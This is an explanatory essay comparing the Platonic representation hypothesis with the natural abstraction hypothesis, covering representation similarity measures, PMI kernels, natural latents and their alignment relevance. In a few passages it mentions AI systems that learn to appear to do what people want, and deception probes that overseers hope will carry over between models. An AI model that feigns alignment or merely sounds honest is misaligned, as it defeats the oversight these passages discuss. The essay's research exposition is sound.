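# The Platonic representation hypothesis and the natural abstraction hypothesis compared

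## The two hypotheses and the question between them

The Platonic representation hypothesis and the natural abstraction hypothesis are two claims about whether different learning systems come to represent the world in the same way. Minyoung Huh, Brian Cheung, Tongzhou Wang and Phillip Isola of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis (the Platonic hypothesis, for short) in 2024. It holds that as artificial neural networks grow more capable, they converge on which things they represent as similar, because they all model the same world. John Wentworth, an independent researcher, developed the natural abstraction hypothesis from about 2020 on for use in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people actually want. It applies to minds in general and holds that the environment determines which high-level concepts are worth having,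 so humans and AI systems should end up with roughly the same ones.

The Platonic results don't necessarily support the natural abstraction hypothesis, though people who hope for natural abstractions cite them and the two hypotheses can sound like more and less ambitious versions of one idea. Two networks might represent the same photographs as similar without sharing any concept that a person would recognise. They might also share such a concept only because both were trained on data that people made.

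### Photographs and captions of dogs

Suppose someone collects a thousand photographs of dogs, each with a caption. A vision network receives a photograph as a grid of pixel values and passes it through a series of layers, each computing a new list of numbers from the previous one. The list at a given layer is a vector with one number for the activity of each artificial neuron, and it is called the network's *representation* of the photograph at that layer. A language model turns the caption into a vector in much the same way.

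Researchers compare the two vectors by their neighbours rather than number by number, because the fortieth neuron in the vision network has nothing to do with the fortieth in the language model. Within one network, similar inputs tend to have nearby vectors, so the photograph of a border collie has neighbours among the photographs (other collies, perhaps, or other black-and-white animals), and its caption has neighbours among the captions. Researchers then check whether the two sets of neighbours match. In Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* (2026), Ilia Sucholutsky of New York University calls this measuring "the similarity of similarities". The full table of similarities between all pairs of inputs is called a *kernel*.

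A *latent variable* is an unobserved quantity that explains why the things a model observes are related. If the left half of a dog photograph is covered, the right half still provides information about it, such as the colour of the coat. Neither half causes the other, but both depend on the dog. A model with a variable for the breed can account for the match between the halves, and between the photograph and its caption, without storing every combination. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) gives a simpler example, in which an observer sees only the rolls of a die and the die's unknown bias is the latent variable that explains them. *Entropy* measures how uncertain such a quantity is, in bits. A fair coin toss has one bit of entropy. If a dog is equally likely to be any of eight breeds, its breed has three bits, because three yes-or-no questions are enough to identify it. If the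 caption names the breed, the entropy of the breed given the caption is zero.

An *abstraction* keeps a little information about a thing and throws away the rest. *Natural Abstractions* (Chan, Lang and Jenner, 2023) gives the example of a mouse running from a cat. The mouse doesn't need to track the cat's individual hairs, because noise washes out their effects before they reach it, but the cat's position and direction matter a great deal. Similarly, a person watching a dog across a park can summarize a very large number of atoms as "dog", with a place, a speed and perhaps a temper.

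If a network has such an abstraction, we would expect it to work as a latent variable, and we would look for it in the network's representation. But a representation is only a vector, and it could support good predictions about dogs even if no part of it stood for "dog" in a form that we could find.

### The Platonic hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) argues that neural networks with different objectives, data and modalities (kinds of input, such as images or text) "are converging to a shared statistical model of reality in their representation spaces". "Reality" here means the joint distribution over the events that produce the data, or how probable each combination of events is. For example, a dog chasing a ball in a park can give rise to both a photograph and a caption. A network that models photographs well has to recover something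 about the events behind them, and so does a network that models captions well. The name comes from Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows that outside objects cast on the wall, with the training data corresponding to the shadows. For one idealised world, the paper also derives the kernel that the networks should share, which is a table of how much more often than chance two events occur together.

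The hypothesis has two parts. The first, which Bansal and colleagues (2021) described as an "Anna Karenina scenario", is that all networks that perform well represent the world in similar ways. The second, which Huh and colleagues add, is that what these networks have in common reflects the statistics of the underlying world. One could accept the first part and still doubt the second. Huh and colleagues also concede in the paper that modalities differ in what they can convey. On their project page, they note that the word "apple" does not reveal whether the fruit is red or green.

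The idea grew out of about a decade of work on how similar separately trained networks are. In 2015 Lenc and Vedaldi cut two vision networks in half and joined the early layers of one to the late layers of the other, with a small learned adapter between them. The hybrid still performed well, even when one network was trained on pictures of objects and the other on pictures of places. Kornblith and colleagues later found that larger networks resembled one another more than smaller ones did. Moschella and colleagues (2022) got a text encoder trained in one language to work with a decoder trained in another, without an adapter.

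According to Quanta Magazine, the MIT group began meeting in early 2023, soon after the release of ChatGPT, to discuss how scaling up affects networks' internal representations. They moved from studying vision alone to studying vision and language because networks trained on the same data may grow alike just by getting better at that dataset's quirks. Similarity between networks trained on different datasets is harder to explain this way, and similarity between a network trained only on images and one trained only on text is harder still. Huh therefore ran Wikipedia pictures through five vision models and the captions through eleven language models, and found that the two groups' representations grew steadily more similar as the models became more capable. Isola has said that half of his colleagues find the hypothesis obvious and the other half find it obviously wrong, and that he was happy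 with the response.

### The natural abstraction hypothesis

Wentworth started from a different puzzle. In the 2022 interview *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* on AXRP, he traces his interest to bacteria and financial markets. Biologists describe *E. coli* as gathering information and pursuing sugar, but they model it with large systems of chemical equations in which nothing is labelled as a goal or a belief. Wentworth wanted a principled way to get from the equations to the goals. He came to think that an agent is itself a high-level abstraction, as are nearly all the things people care about.

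Wentworth's post *Alignment By Default* (2020) illustrates the problem with trees. A simulation of every molecule in a forest would contain all the information about its trees and predict the forest perfectly, but it would not mark out which molecules make up a tree. Predictive power alone therefore does not produce the concept. Yet in many trained networks, a single neuron or a single direction in activation space responds to trees. Wentworth argues that this happens because real systems cannot store every molecular detail. They keep the information that matters at a distance, and in a forest that information is organized into trees. The argument depends heavily on this limited capacity, which the shorthand "the world determines the concepts" omits.

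The standard statement followed in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021), where Wentworth divides the hypothesis into three claims:

- *Abstractability.* For most physical systems, a summary far smaller than the system holds all the information that is relevant far away from it. A gear contains a vast number of atoms, but its angle of rotation is enough to predict the rest of the gearbox.
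- *Human-compatibility.* These summaries are the concepts that people use in everyday thought and language.
- *Convergence.* Minds of a wide variety of designs arrive at roughly these summaries and reason with them.

Some of these claims could be true while others are false. The world might abstract well while human concepts follow some other pattern, shaped by our senses or social lives. Machines might converge on summaries that people have no words for. Wentworth treats abstractability and human-compatibility as empirical questions, and hopes eventually to prove theorems about convergence. He and David Lorell have since made the mathematics more precise with the *natural latent*, a kind of latent variable that one modeller can be sure of translating into another's terms.

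It is less clear how wide a "wide variety" is. When asked in the AXRP interview which class of agents he had in mind, Wentworth said the mathematics did not yet address the question. AISafety.info, in an introduction for beginners, interprets the claim as covering aliens and superintelligences. That is a much broader claim than the Platonic hypothesis makes, and experiments on present-day networks could not test all of it.

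### An older relative in interpretability

Researchers who study the inner workings of networks made a convergence claim before the Platonic paper. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, proposed that "analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks", a claim known as universality. A feature is a direction in a layer's activations, often just one neuron, that responds to some property of the input, such as a curve or a floppy ear. A circuit is a group of features and the weights that connect them. Universality is more specific than the Platonic paper's claim that models agree about which inputs are similar. Yao and Feucht (2024), in *Universality*, draw the same contrast between the Platonic paper and work on "Rosetta neurons", individual neurons in different vision models that respond to the same pattern.

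The evidence in 2020 was thin, and Olah and colleagues called it anecdotal. They had found curve detectors and a few other low-level features in several vision architectures. They also warned that different features can look like a match. A detector for fur texture in one network and a detector for dogs' bodies in another would be active on nearly the same photographs, since most dogs have fur. Telling them apart would require pictures that show one without the other, such as a hairless dog or a fur coat.

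### How the hypotheses came to be compared

The MIT group did not present its work as a test of natural abstractions. The project page of Huh and colleagues lists similar arguments, from Plato to a 2024 paper on causal world models, but does not include Wentworth's. Alignment researchers made the connection. Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions*, a survey of alignment research, lists the Platonic paper among the outputs of the natural abstractions agenda. Wentworth and Lorell open their 2025 paper by arguing that concepts already converge in practice. They give three kinds of evidence: people learn each other's words from a handful of examples, neural networks contain a good deal of structure that people can interpret, and different networks largely agree with one another. They cite Huh and colleagues for the third. They conclude that convergence is "the default outcome to at least a large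 extent".

The citation supports only part of that conclusion. Agreement between networks is relevant to Wentworth's convergence claim, but only for minds that are neural networks. It is not by itself evidence of human-compatibility, since two networks could agree on something foreign to us. Wentworth and Lorell also say theorems are necessary because two models can make identical predictions with entirely different internals, a difficulty they trace to the philosopher W. V. Quine. Wentworth's example, from the AXRP interview, is a system that encrypts all its inputs and decrypts its outputs. Its behaviour could be optimal while its internal computations looked like noise.

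The sharpest dispute over the inference is in a May 2026 forum post, *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, which calls the Platonic hypothesis the "academic relative" of natural abstractions and accepts that learners converge. It compares them to sharks and dolphins, which have similar bodies because both had to swim fast through water. Octopuses hunt in the same water but look nothing like either, because they have no spine. Concepts might likewise be shared only by learners with similar data, pressures and construction. On this reading, most of the evidence offered for natural abstractions supports only this weaker claim. One reader objected that if the pressures that matter are just accurate prediction and efficient use of resources, nearly every mind faces them and the two positions hardly differ. The disagreement is therefore about how much else learners must have in common before they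 converge, which experiments can partly answer. Other critics in 2026 challenge the Platonic hypothesis directly. EPFL's *Do AI systems learn the same view of the world?* questions what the similarity scores mean, while *Reality and Practice* accepts the scores but denies that the Platonic reading follows from them.

### What the convergence might be good for

The most hopeful conclusion is that capable networks share *human-compatible concepts*. This matters for alignment because people care about things like dogs, children and promises, while a machine's internals are numbers. An instruction to protect children is only as good as whatever inside the machine corresponds to "children". If that correspondence forms reliably, developers could look for the concept and build a goal around it, and AISafety.info sees no fundamental barrier to doing so even in a superintelligence. But a system that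 has a concept may not care about it. In *Alignment By Default*, Wentworth gave about a 70% chance that a broad class of predictive systems contains a simple embedding of human values, but only about a 10% chance that AI would turn out aligned by that route in the short term. He mainly expected it to fail because the system would learn to look as if it does what people want.

A more modest possibility is that *interpretability tools carry over between models*. A researcher might train a probe (a simple classifier that reads a concept off the representation) to detect deception in one model, then want to use it on the next. This requires the two models to arrange the relevant information in the same way, up to a learnable translation. It does not require the arrangement to be natural in Wentworth's sense, or to suit human thinking throughout. Whether tools carry over matters a great deal in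 practice because models are replaced so often. Without universality, Olah and colleagues wrote, researchers would have to focus on a few especially important models and "hope they stop changing every year".

Or the networks may share *only the structure that capable prediction requires*. Any system that predicts photographs or captions well must somehow distinguish dogs from wolves, so good systems will share such distinctions, and will agree more as they improve. Huh and colleagues found some evidence of this link: language models whose representations were closer to a vision model's also did better on tests of common sense and mathematics. If this is the full explanation, a safety team learns from a high similarity score only that a new model is competent, which a benchmark could also have shown. The score would give no assurance about a concept such as honesty in cases where being honest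 and merely sounding honest lead to the same predictions, which is where an overseer most needs to distinguish the two.

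## What the Platonic hypothesis says models share

The Platonic hypothesis concerns how inputs relate to one another inside a network, and the vectors themselves can differ. Ramidi and Scharp explain in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) that if the same language model is trained twice on the same text, from different random starting points, the vector for "cat" will point in a different direction each time. In both runs, though, it will lie near the vector for "kitten" and far from the vector for "truck".

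### Measuring agreement between two models

Huh and colleagues write a representation as a function f that turns an input x into a vector f(x). Each entry in its kernel, the table of similarities, is then

K(x, y) = ⟨f(x), f(y)⟩

where the angle brackets stand for the inner product: multiply the two vectors entry by entry and add up the results. For vectors of a fixed length, the inner product is larger the more closely they point the same way. A measure of agreement then takes two kernels and returns a single number. When one model handles photographs and the other captions, it compares the similarity of two photographs with the similarity of their captions.

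The paper's main measure is the mutual nearest-neighbour score, which is the average fraction of an input's nearest neighbours that two models have in common. For example, a vision model and a language model could be compared on six captioned photographs, using the three nearest neighbours of each. If photograph 1 has neighbours 2, 3 and 5 in the vision model, and caption 1 has neighbours 2, 5 and 6 in the language model, the lists share two of three entries, so input 1 scores 2/3. If the other five inputs share one, two, one, three and one neighbours, the total is 10 out of a possible 18, and the two models score about 0.56.

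That is slightly less agreement than chance would produce. Two lists of three picked at random from the same five candidates share 60% of their entries on average. The chance level falls as the collection grows. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) puts it at just under 1% for ten neighbours among 1,024 inputs, the setting of the best-known experiment.

The score ignores the order of the neighbours and everything outside the two lists. Huh and colleagues first tried centered kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the whole tables of similarities, but found only a very weak trend, even among models of the same modality. They defend the switch by saying that it may not matter exactly how similar an orange is to Bill Gates. That is reasonable for many purposes, but the experiments therefore test a weaker claim than the theory's prediction that the kernels themselves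 match.

### The argument for a common kernel

The theory assumes an idealised world, a sequence of discrete events drawn from an unknown distribution. Each modality observes the events through a fixed one-to-one function, so every event produces one observation and no two events produce the same one. An event might be an orange patch, which appears as a pixel in a photo and as the word "orange" in a text.

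Now take a learner that receives only one kind of observation, in pairs. Some are positive pairs, two observations that occurred within a set time of each other. The rest are negative pairs, two observations drawn independently. A *contrastive learner* has to tell the two kinds apart using only the inner product of its vectors for the two observations. Write P(a, b) for the probability that a positive pair consists of a and b, and p for the share of pairs that are positive. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a given pair is positive are

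p/(1 − p) × P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))

The learner does best when its inner product equals the logarithm of these odds:

⟨f(a), f(b)⟩ = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))] + constant

The first term on the right is the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of a and b, and the table of its values for all pairs is the PMI kernel. If red, orange and blue each make up a tenth of all observations, chance alone would put red and orange together in 1% of pairs, and likewise red and blue. If red and orange make up 4% of positive pairs, that is four times the chance rate, so their PMI is log 4, or about 1.39. If red and blue make up only 0.5%, their PMI is about −0.69. The constant raises every entry equally, so it doesn't change which colours are most similar.

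If observations correspond one-to-one with underlying events, the result also holds across modalities. If the word "orange" appears exactly when an orange patch does, replacing pixels with words changes the labels but not the probabilities. An image learner and a text learner therefore arrive at the same PMI kernel, up to their constants, even if neither has seen the other's data. This is also the PMI kernel of the underlying events, and Huh and colleagues offer it as one concrete candidate for the "shared statistical model of reality". On their project page, they call the analysis "a starting point for a fuller theory".

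The derivation also assumes that suitable vectors exist, but not every table of numbers can be a table of inner products. Huh and colleagues prove that adding a constant to the PMI kernel turns it into such a table if the world is smooth enough. This means that different events never occur together more often than chance, that all pairs of different events have similar PMI values, and that each event recurs near itself often enough. Red and orange in the example above violate this condition. It is sufficient but not necessary, and Huh and colleagues call it "somewhat strict" and note that convergence doesn't require an exact fit.

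A larger gap concerns the training objective. The PMI kernel is the optimum for a particular family of contrastive losses. For another contrastive loss, the spectral loss, the optimum is the ratio itself rather than its logarithm. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) therefore predicts that networks trained with the two kinds of loss will agree about which things are more similar than others but disagree about the distances. A neighbour score could not detect that disagreement. The language models in the 2024 experiments were trained to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word), not with a contrastive loss. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2026) shows that this objective determines a model's vectors at best up to an invertible linear map. Such a map can stretch some directions and shrink others, which changes the kernel.

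### When a caption leaves something out

The cross-modal step fails whenever observation loses information. For example, a ball might appear near a dog in a park four times as often as chance, but near a dog on a sofa only a fifth as often as chance. A vision model can give these pairs different similarities, log 4 and log 0.2. If the caption reads "a dog" in both cases, a text model can learn only one similarity for both pairs. When the two dog scenes are equally common, the caption occurs near the ball 2.1 times as often as chance, the average of the two ratios. The resulting similarity, log 2.1, matches neither of the vision model's values, and more captions of the same kind would not help.

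Huh and colleagues acknowledge this limit. Their argument strictly holds only for one-to-one observation, and they doubt that language can convey what it is like to watch a total solar eclipse, or that an image can convey "I believe in the freedom of speech". They suggest a weaker version, in which agreement rises only to a cap set by the information the two inputs share and the capacity of each model. They leave the proof to later work and say that the cap "might or might not be practically important".

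Two years later Balestriero and LeCun proved a related theorem for joint-embedding predictive architectures, or JEPAs, which learn to give similar vectors to two views of related things. In a one-to-one world, image and text JEPAs learn the same vectors up to a rotation, provided that their training pairs link the same states of the world and the best solution is unique. For worlds that are not one-to-one, they proved that the part of a representation that encodes details such as a caption's wording does not contribute to cross-modal agreement. They estimated the size of that part using photographs with five captions each. In a text model trained to match different captions of the same photograph, the scene accounted for about 0.80 of the leading directions of the representation, compared with 0.61 in a next-token model trained on the same captions.

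Balestriero and LeCun acknowledge that real captions still fall outside the main theorem. Li (2026), in *Same-State Pairs Make One JEPA Proof of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis Vacuous*, adds that the uniqueness condition fails when both views in every training pair determine the same state. The training objective then has many equally good solutions, some of them completely unrelated to each other. This criticism doesn't affect the result about lost directions, but that result only sets an upper limit on agreement and can't guarantee any.

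Doshi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *A theory of platonic representations in language models*, drop the assumption of one-to-one observation. They generated pairs of artificial languages whose grammars had the same upper-level rules but different lower-level ones, so that a sentence and its translation had the same abstract content in different surface forms. Small transformers trained on these languages represented translations most similarly in their middle layers, even when a separate model learned each language. The similarity was never complete, because predicting the next token also requires the surface details. This account seems to describe photographs and captions better than the original idealisation does, and it predicts that representations will be only partly shared.

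### The experiments of 2024

In the Platonic paper's first experiment, Huh and colleagues counted how many of 19 image-classification tasks each of 78 vision models solved, where solving a task meant reaching at least 80% of the best model's result. They grouped the models by the number of tasks solved and averaged the mutual nearest-neighbour score within each group, using ten neighbours and 1,000 photographs of places. The groups that solved more tasks had higher average scores, meaning their models' representations were more alike. But 49 of the 78 models shared one small architecture and one contrastive loss, and differed mainly in their training images, some of which were synthetic. A model trained on unusual synthetic pictures is likely to be both weak and unlike the others, so the trend may partly reflect the training data.

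Huh and colleagues compared language and vision models on 1,024 pairs of Wikipedia pictures and captions, again using ten neighbours. They compared every layer of the language model with every layer of the vision model and kept the highest score. Language models that predicted web text better also agreed more with the vision models, and the relationship was roughly linear. CLIP, a vision model trained on images and their captions, agreed with the language models more than the other vision models did, but lost some of that agreement after further training on image classification.

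The scores only reached 0.16 out of 1. A picture and its caption thus had one or two of their ten neighbours in common, where chance would give about a tenth of one. Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining gap was noise or a real difference between the models. (Later work also recalibrated the scores themselves, after Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that larger networks can inflate them.)

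Larger language models have not closed the gap. On the same Wikipedia benchmark, Balestriero and LeCun measured an alignment with a mid-sized vision model of 0.154 for Qwen2.5-72B and 0.184 for their own text model, which has 109 million parameters. They trained their model to match different descriptions of the same image. An image-captioning model wrote two thirds of those descriptions, so some information about images entered the training indirectly. When Koepke and colleagues extended the original comparison to 55 language models, the upward trend partly continued on the kinds of language benchmark used in 2024 but levelled off on tests of reasoning and general knowledge.

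Richer observations raise the score. Huh and colleagues took photographs with very detailed captions, had a language model summarise the captions to various lengths, and found that agreement rose with caption length. *Dynamic Reflections* (Zhu, Han and colleagues, 2025) tested video clips that each had ten captions by different people. The best score was about 0.21 with one frame and one caption, and it came close to 0.4 in some cases with many frames and several captions, without any retraining. A good part of the original gap therefore came from what the models were shown.

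Sparse captions probably don't explain the whole gap between vision and language models. Koepke and colleagues wrote captions of up to 500 words for ImageNet photographs and found that alignment stopped improving somewhere between 100 and 250 words. Vision and language models were then still less aligned with each other than two vision models were. Kutlu (2026) reports in *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations* that sparse captions can also distort comparisons between language models. Kutlu used several captions of each scene to separate their shared content from the wording of individual captions. With single captions, a sentence encoder with 22 million parameters was more closely aligned with a vision model than every 7-billion-parameter language model tested. After the correction, it fell behind one family of language models on the video data.

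### Colours in pictures and in words

Huh and colleagues' colour study comes closest to testing the PMI kernel directly. They sampled 300,000 pairs of pixels lying within four pixels of each other in small photographs and computed the PMI from how often each pair of colours occurred together. They then placed the colours in three dimensions so that colours with high PMI lay close together. For language, they put each of 20 colour words into three plain sentences, such as "This color is red", and used the distances between the resulting vectors within each of two language models. One model was contrastive and the other had learned to predict missing words.

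All three layouts roughly matched CIELAB, a colour space designed so that equal distances correspond to equal perceived differences. The language result reproduced an earlier finding by Abdou and colleagues, and the image result was new. The match is striking for such simple statistics, although it covers 20 words, and each layout was rotated, scaled and flipped to fit CIELAB before the comparison. Colour is also a favourable case because neighbouring pixels usually belong to the same surface, where colour changes gradually, so colours that occur together mostly look alike.

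Text alone can contain this kind of structure for things other than colour. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) analyses words that are more common at certain times of year. If each word is most common at one time of year and becomes rarer away from it, then how often two words occur together, relative to chance, depends only on the time between their peaks. A PMI kernel built from these words arranges them in a loop that follows the calendar, even if no text in the data mentions that the year is a cycle.

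### What the authors expect to follow

Huh and colleagues propose three pressures that could drive convergence. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for only a few, so general-purpose models have less room to differ. Larger models are more likely to find the best representation, if there is one. Deep networks tend towards simple solutions, and larger networks do so more strongly, which should keep them from fitting the same data in needlessly different ways. Huh and colleagues also concede that researchers' preference for human-like systems may contribute.

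If the hypothesis is right, data from one modality should help with another. The best vision model should therefore be trained on sentences as well as images, and some amount of text should help as much as an extra image. *Better Together* (Gupta, Sundaram and colleagues, 2025), from Isola's group, tested this idea by training a single network alternately on images and unpaired text, which improved its performance on image tasks. The paper also measured how many words help training as much as one image. In a synthetic test, an extra sample from the second modality helped more than one from the modality being modelled.

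Translation between models should also be easy, because a simple function should connect two aligned representations. Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Plato's Key*, tested this on factual recall in 12 language models. They took one model's internal state at the word "France", rotated and rescaled it, and put it in place of another model's state at "Germany" in the prompt "The capital of Germany is". The second model then answered "Paris". The median success rate for such transfers was 41%, compared with 55% when the researchers used the second model's own state for "France". The test covered only language models. Huh and colleagues expect translation between language and vision to take some experience. They give the example of a person born blind who gains sight, who should learn to match shapes they see to shapes they know by touch soon, but not immediately.

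These predictions apply only to systems that have to do well at many tasks. A program that predicts protein structures and one that keeps a car in its lane may have little in common, and each may do better with shortcuts unrelated to a general model of the world. Huh and colleagues also note that robotics had not yet shown the same convergence as vision and language, partly because slow and expensive hardware limits its data.

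More tentatively, "The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" suggests that larger models may hallucinate less, since they would be converging on an accurate model of reality, provided their training data is diverse and loses little information. It similarly argues that larger models should reflect the biases in their data more accurately and exaggerate them less. The paper comes no closer than this to discussing human values. The PMI kernel records how often events occur together, and a model could match it perfectly without preferring any of those events to others.

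## What the natural abstraction hypothesis says minds share

The natural abstraction hypothesis concerns what information minds keep about a thing, rather than which inputs they treat as alike. Wentworth's mathematical work on it starts from his claim that an abstraction summarises the information about a thing that matters far away from it. He asked how much of the detail in one part of the world helps predict another part.

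### Information that travels far

In the game of Telephone, players whisper a message down a line, and it usually comes out garbled. Wentworth's 2021 post *The Telephone Theorem* models the physical world in the same way. A thermometer some distance from a toaster can detect the toaster's temperature only through the air between them, and each layer of air responds only to its neighbours.

The argument uses *mutual information*, the number of bits by which learning one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. If M0 is the original message and Mn is the version after n whispers, the mutual information between them can fall with each whisper but never rise, because each player knows only what the previous one passed on. Since it also can't fall below zero, it must level off, and from then on each whisper loses almost nothing. Players far down the line therefore preserve almost perfectly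 whatever information about the original message reaches them.

Wentworth then works out what perfect preservation requires. Some function of each message must always equal some function of the next:

f(Mn) = g(Mn+1) with probability 1

These functions must also contain all the information that the two messages give about M0. Wentworth calls such a relation a *deterministic constraint*. In Telephone, the length of the message would be preserved if every player kept it exactly the same, even if the words changed.

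Noisy copying can also preserve information if there are enough copies. Suppose someone cuts two pieces of string to match an original, throws the original away, cuts two new pieces to match each of those, and so on. Every cut adds an independent error, so no single string preserves the original length. But the errors partly cancel in the average of each generation, and that average changes less and less from one generation to the next. However long this continues, the average is at least as good a guide to the original length as one string cut directly from it.

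The theorem doesn't guarantee that the surviving information is simple. Leon Lang's *Making the Telephone Theorem and Its Proof Precise* restates the result for variables with finitely many values. In that version, the preserved quantity is the probability distribution over M0 given the current message, which could be as complicated as the message itself. One reader of Wentworth's post called the mathematics "pretty tautological" for this reason. The same reader noted that the theorem covers what distant things reveal about one fixed source. It doesn't show that a single summary of the source is enough to predict everything far from it.

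### The ideal gas

In a gas, the surviving information is simple. Each collision between two molecules magnifies any uncertainty about their velocities. If every collision made the uncertainty ten times larger, an observer who knew the velocities to 20 decimal places would know almost nothing useful about them after about 20 collisions. Knowing 40 decimal places would only delay this by another 20 collisions, and a molecule in ordinary air collides billions of times every second.

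Wentworth uses this example in *The Plan* (2025), an annual update on his research. After a short time, the only useful facts left are those that collisions cannot change: the total energy, the number of molecules and the volume of the box. The best possible prediction is then the Maxwell–Boltzmann distribution, a standard formula for the spread of molecular speeds, calculated from those quantities. A superintelligence or an alien would do no better, whatever the design of its mind, because it too would be somewhat uncertain how the gas started out. Nate Soares, an alignment researcher who had pursued a similar idea independently, described this as a plateau, because once an observer knows the energy, more intelligence does not improve its predictions until the observer can simulate every molecule exactly.

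But few everyday concepts correspond to conserved quantities such as energy, so Wentworth needed a weaker condition that could also cover concepts like windows and dogs. He found one in how a thermometer works. It touches only a tiny part of a gas but gives the temperature of the whole, because every sizeable region has the same temperature. This information is *redundant*, meaning that many parts of the system contain it. Temperature also *mediates* between regions, meaning that once an observer knows it, the exact state of one region gives almost no further information about the state of a distant one. A variable with both properties is a natural latent.

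### The translation theorem

Wentworth and Lorell use natural latents to answer a question about two agents, Alice and Bob. Each has a probabilistic model of the same two observations, X1 and X2, and explains them with a latent variable, Λ_A for Alice and Λ_B for Bob. Alice knows almost nothing about how Bob thinks, but she wants to be certain that her latent is a function of his, so that anyone who knew Λ_B could in principle work out Λ_A.

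The theorem has two assumptions. Alice and Bob must give the same probability to every combination of X1 and X2. Each agent's latent must also satisfy mediation, which means that it accounts for the whole connection between the two observations:

P(X1, X2 | Λ) = P(X1 | Λ) × P(X2 | Λ)

Alice then has her guarantee if and only if her latent also satisfies redundancy, which means that she could work it out from either observation alone:

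Λ_A = f1(X1) = f2(X2)

For example, suppose that X1 and X2 are photographs of the same dog on different days. Each shows only the dog's breed and its pose, and the two poses are unrelated. Either photograph reveals the breed, and the breed explains everything the photographs have in common, so breed is a natural latent. Bob's latent might combine the breed with the pose in the first photograph, or divide each breed into several types. Either way, it determines the breed. If Bob's latent were only the dog's size, it would not determine the breed, but it would also violate mediation, because size does not explain why both photographs show a poodle and not some other dog of the same size.

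To prove that redundancy is sufficient, let Λ be any mediator and R anything redundant, so that R = f1(X1) = f2(X2). Because Λ is a mediator, X1 and X2 are independent given any single value of Λ, so f1(X1) and f2(X2) are independent too. But they are also always equal, and two quantities can be both independent and always equal only if neither varies. Each value of Λ therefore allows only one value of R, which makes R a function of Λ. *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents*, an earlier post on the same result, compares the mediator to a pipe between X1 and X2. If the same information is at both ends and the pipe is the only connection, the information must also be in the pipe.

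To see why redundancy is necessary, suppose Bob uses X1 as his latent. Once he knows X1, it can no longer vary, so it is independent of X2 and mediation holds. Alice's guarantee has to cover this case, so her latent must be a function of X1. Bob could equally have used X2, so her latent must also be a function of X2, and these two requirements together make up redundancy.

If Bob's latent is a whole photograph, he hardly has a concept of breed, even though someone could calculate the breed from the photograph. The theorem therefore guarantees that Alice's concept is translatable, but not that Bob shares it. Each latent determines the other only if both agents have natural latents over the same observations.

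Wentworth and Lorell argue less formally that real minds will tend to use natural latents. A natural latent is the smallest mediator, meaning that every other mediator contains at least as much information. A system that predicts some observations from others, but can pass only a little information between them, therefore has a reason to pass on the natural latent. The natural latent is also the largest redundant variable, which makes it useful to a system that can't rely on any single input. These arguments matter more to the natural abstraction hypothesis than the theorem does, because the hypothesis is about what minds actually learn. However, nobody has yet turned the arguments into a proof.

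### Two batches of coin flips

Few concepts satisfy the conditions exactly, so Wentworth and Lorell prove a version that tolerates errors, which they measure in bits. The redundancy error, ε_red, is the most uncertainty about R that can remain after seeing only one of the observations. The mediation error, ε_med, is the amount that X1 and X2 still reveal about each other once the mediator is known. The uncertainty about R given the mediator then has a limit:

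H(R | Λ) ≤ ε_med + 2 × ε_red

In their worked example, Carol has a coin of unknown bias, and she considers every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely. She flips it 1,000 times and notes the median, which shows whether heads or tails came up more often. Then she does the same with another 1,000 flips. The mediator Λ is the coin's bias. The flips are independent given the bias, so the mediation error is zero.

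The median is R, and it is nearly redundant. If the coin lands heads 70% of the time, both batches will almost certainly have a majority of heads. The batches are likely to disagree only if the coin is close to fair. With 1,000 flips, Carol can estimate the bias to within roughly 0.03, so the doubtful coins have a bias between about 0.47 and 0.53, which covers 6% of the possibilities. For those coins, the median of one batch leaves close to one bit of uncertainty about the other, and for the rest it leaves almost none. The average uncertainty should be about 0.06 bits, and the exact calculation gives 0.058.

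The theorem then guarantees that the bias determines the median to within 0 + 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits. A direct calculation gives about 0.04 bits, so the bound is correct but somewhat loose.

The choice of observations affects how useful such a guarantee is. Wentworth and Lorell consider 1,000 rolls of a die with unknown bias. The error bound grows with the number of observations, so it is loose if each roll counts as a separate observation. If the rolls are instead grouped into two observations of 500, each half gives a good estimate of the bias and the bound is much tighter.

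### When a natural latent exists

Two observations have an exact natural latent only if they are independent given the value of some deterministic constraint between them. The photographs of the dog meet this condition, because the breed in one always matches the breed in the other and they have nothing else in common.

Correlation alone does not guarantee a useful natural latent. Suppose two judges at a dog show each pass half of the dogs and give the same verdict 75% of the time. Neither verdict reveals anything about the other with certainty, so there is no exact natural latent. Approximate ones are not much use either. If the latent is the first judge's verdict, 0.81 of its one bit remains uncertain given the second judge's verdict. A latent that never varies has no redundancy error, but it leaves out 0.19 bits of shared information. That error might be acceptable if the observations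 shared ten bits, but 0.19 bits is all that these two verdicts share.

It is therefore an open question how many human concepts are natural latents, even approximately. Wentworth and Lorell's examples of natural latents are mostly physical or statistical: a gas, a die, and a random process in which one component of the state stays the same while the rest gets thoroughly mixed. They acknowledge that natural latents don't always exist.

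A reader of one of their earlier posts asked about dogs. A single atom isn't enough to tell whether it belongs to a dog, a cat or an elephant, so "dog" is not redundant across atoms. Wentworth replied that they were working on this problem. Requiring that the concept be identifiable from every atom alone is too strict. Requiring only that it be identifiable from all the atoms but one is too lenient, because people can recognise a dog from far less. He wants a condition in between, perhaps that most random samples of 2% of the atoms are enough. The simplest version of that condition fails because it also admits artificial codes in which a message can be recovered from any 2% of the pieces but a single piece gives no information about it.

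### The critics and Wentworth's replies

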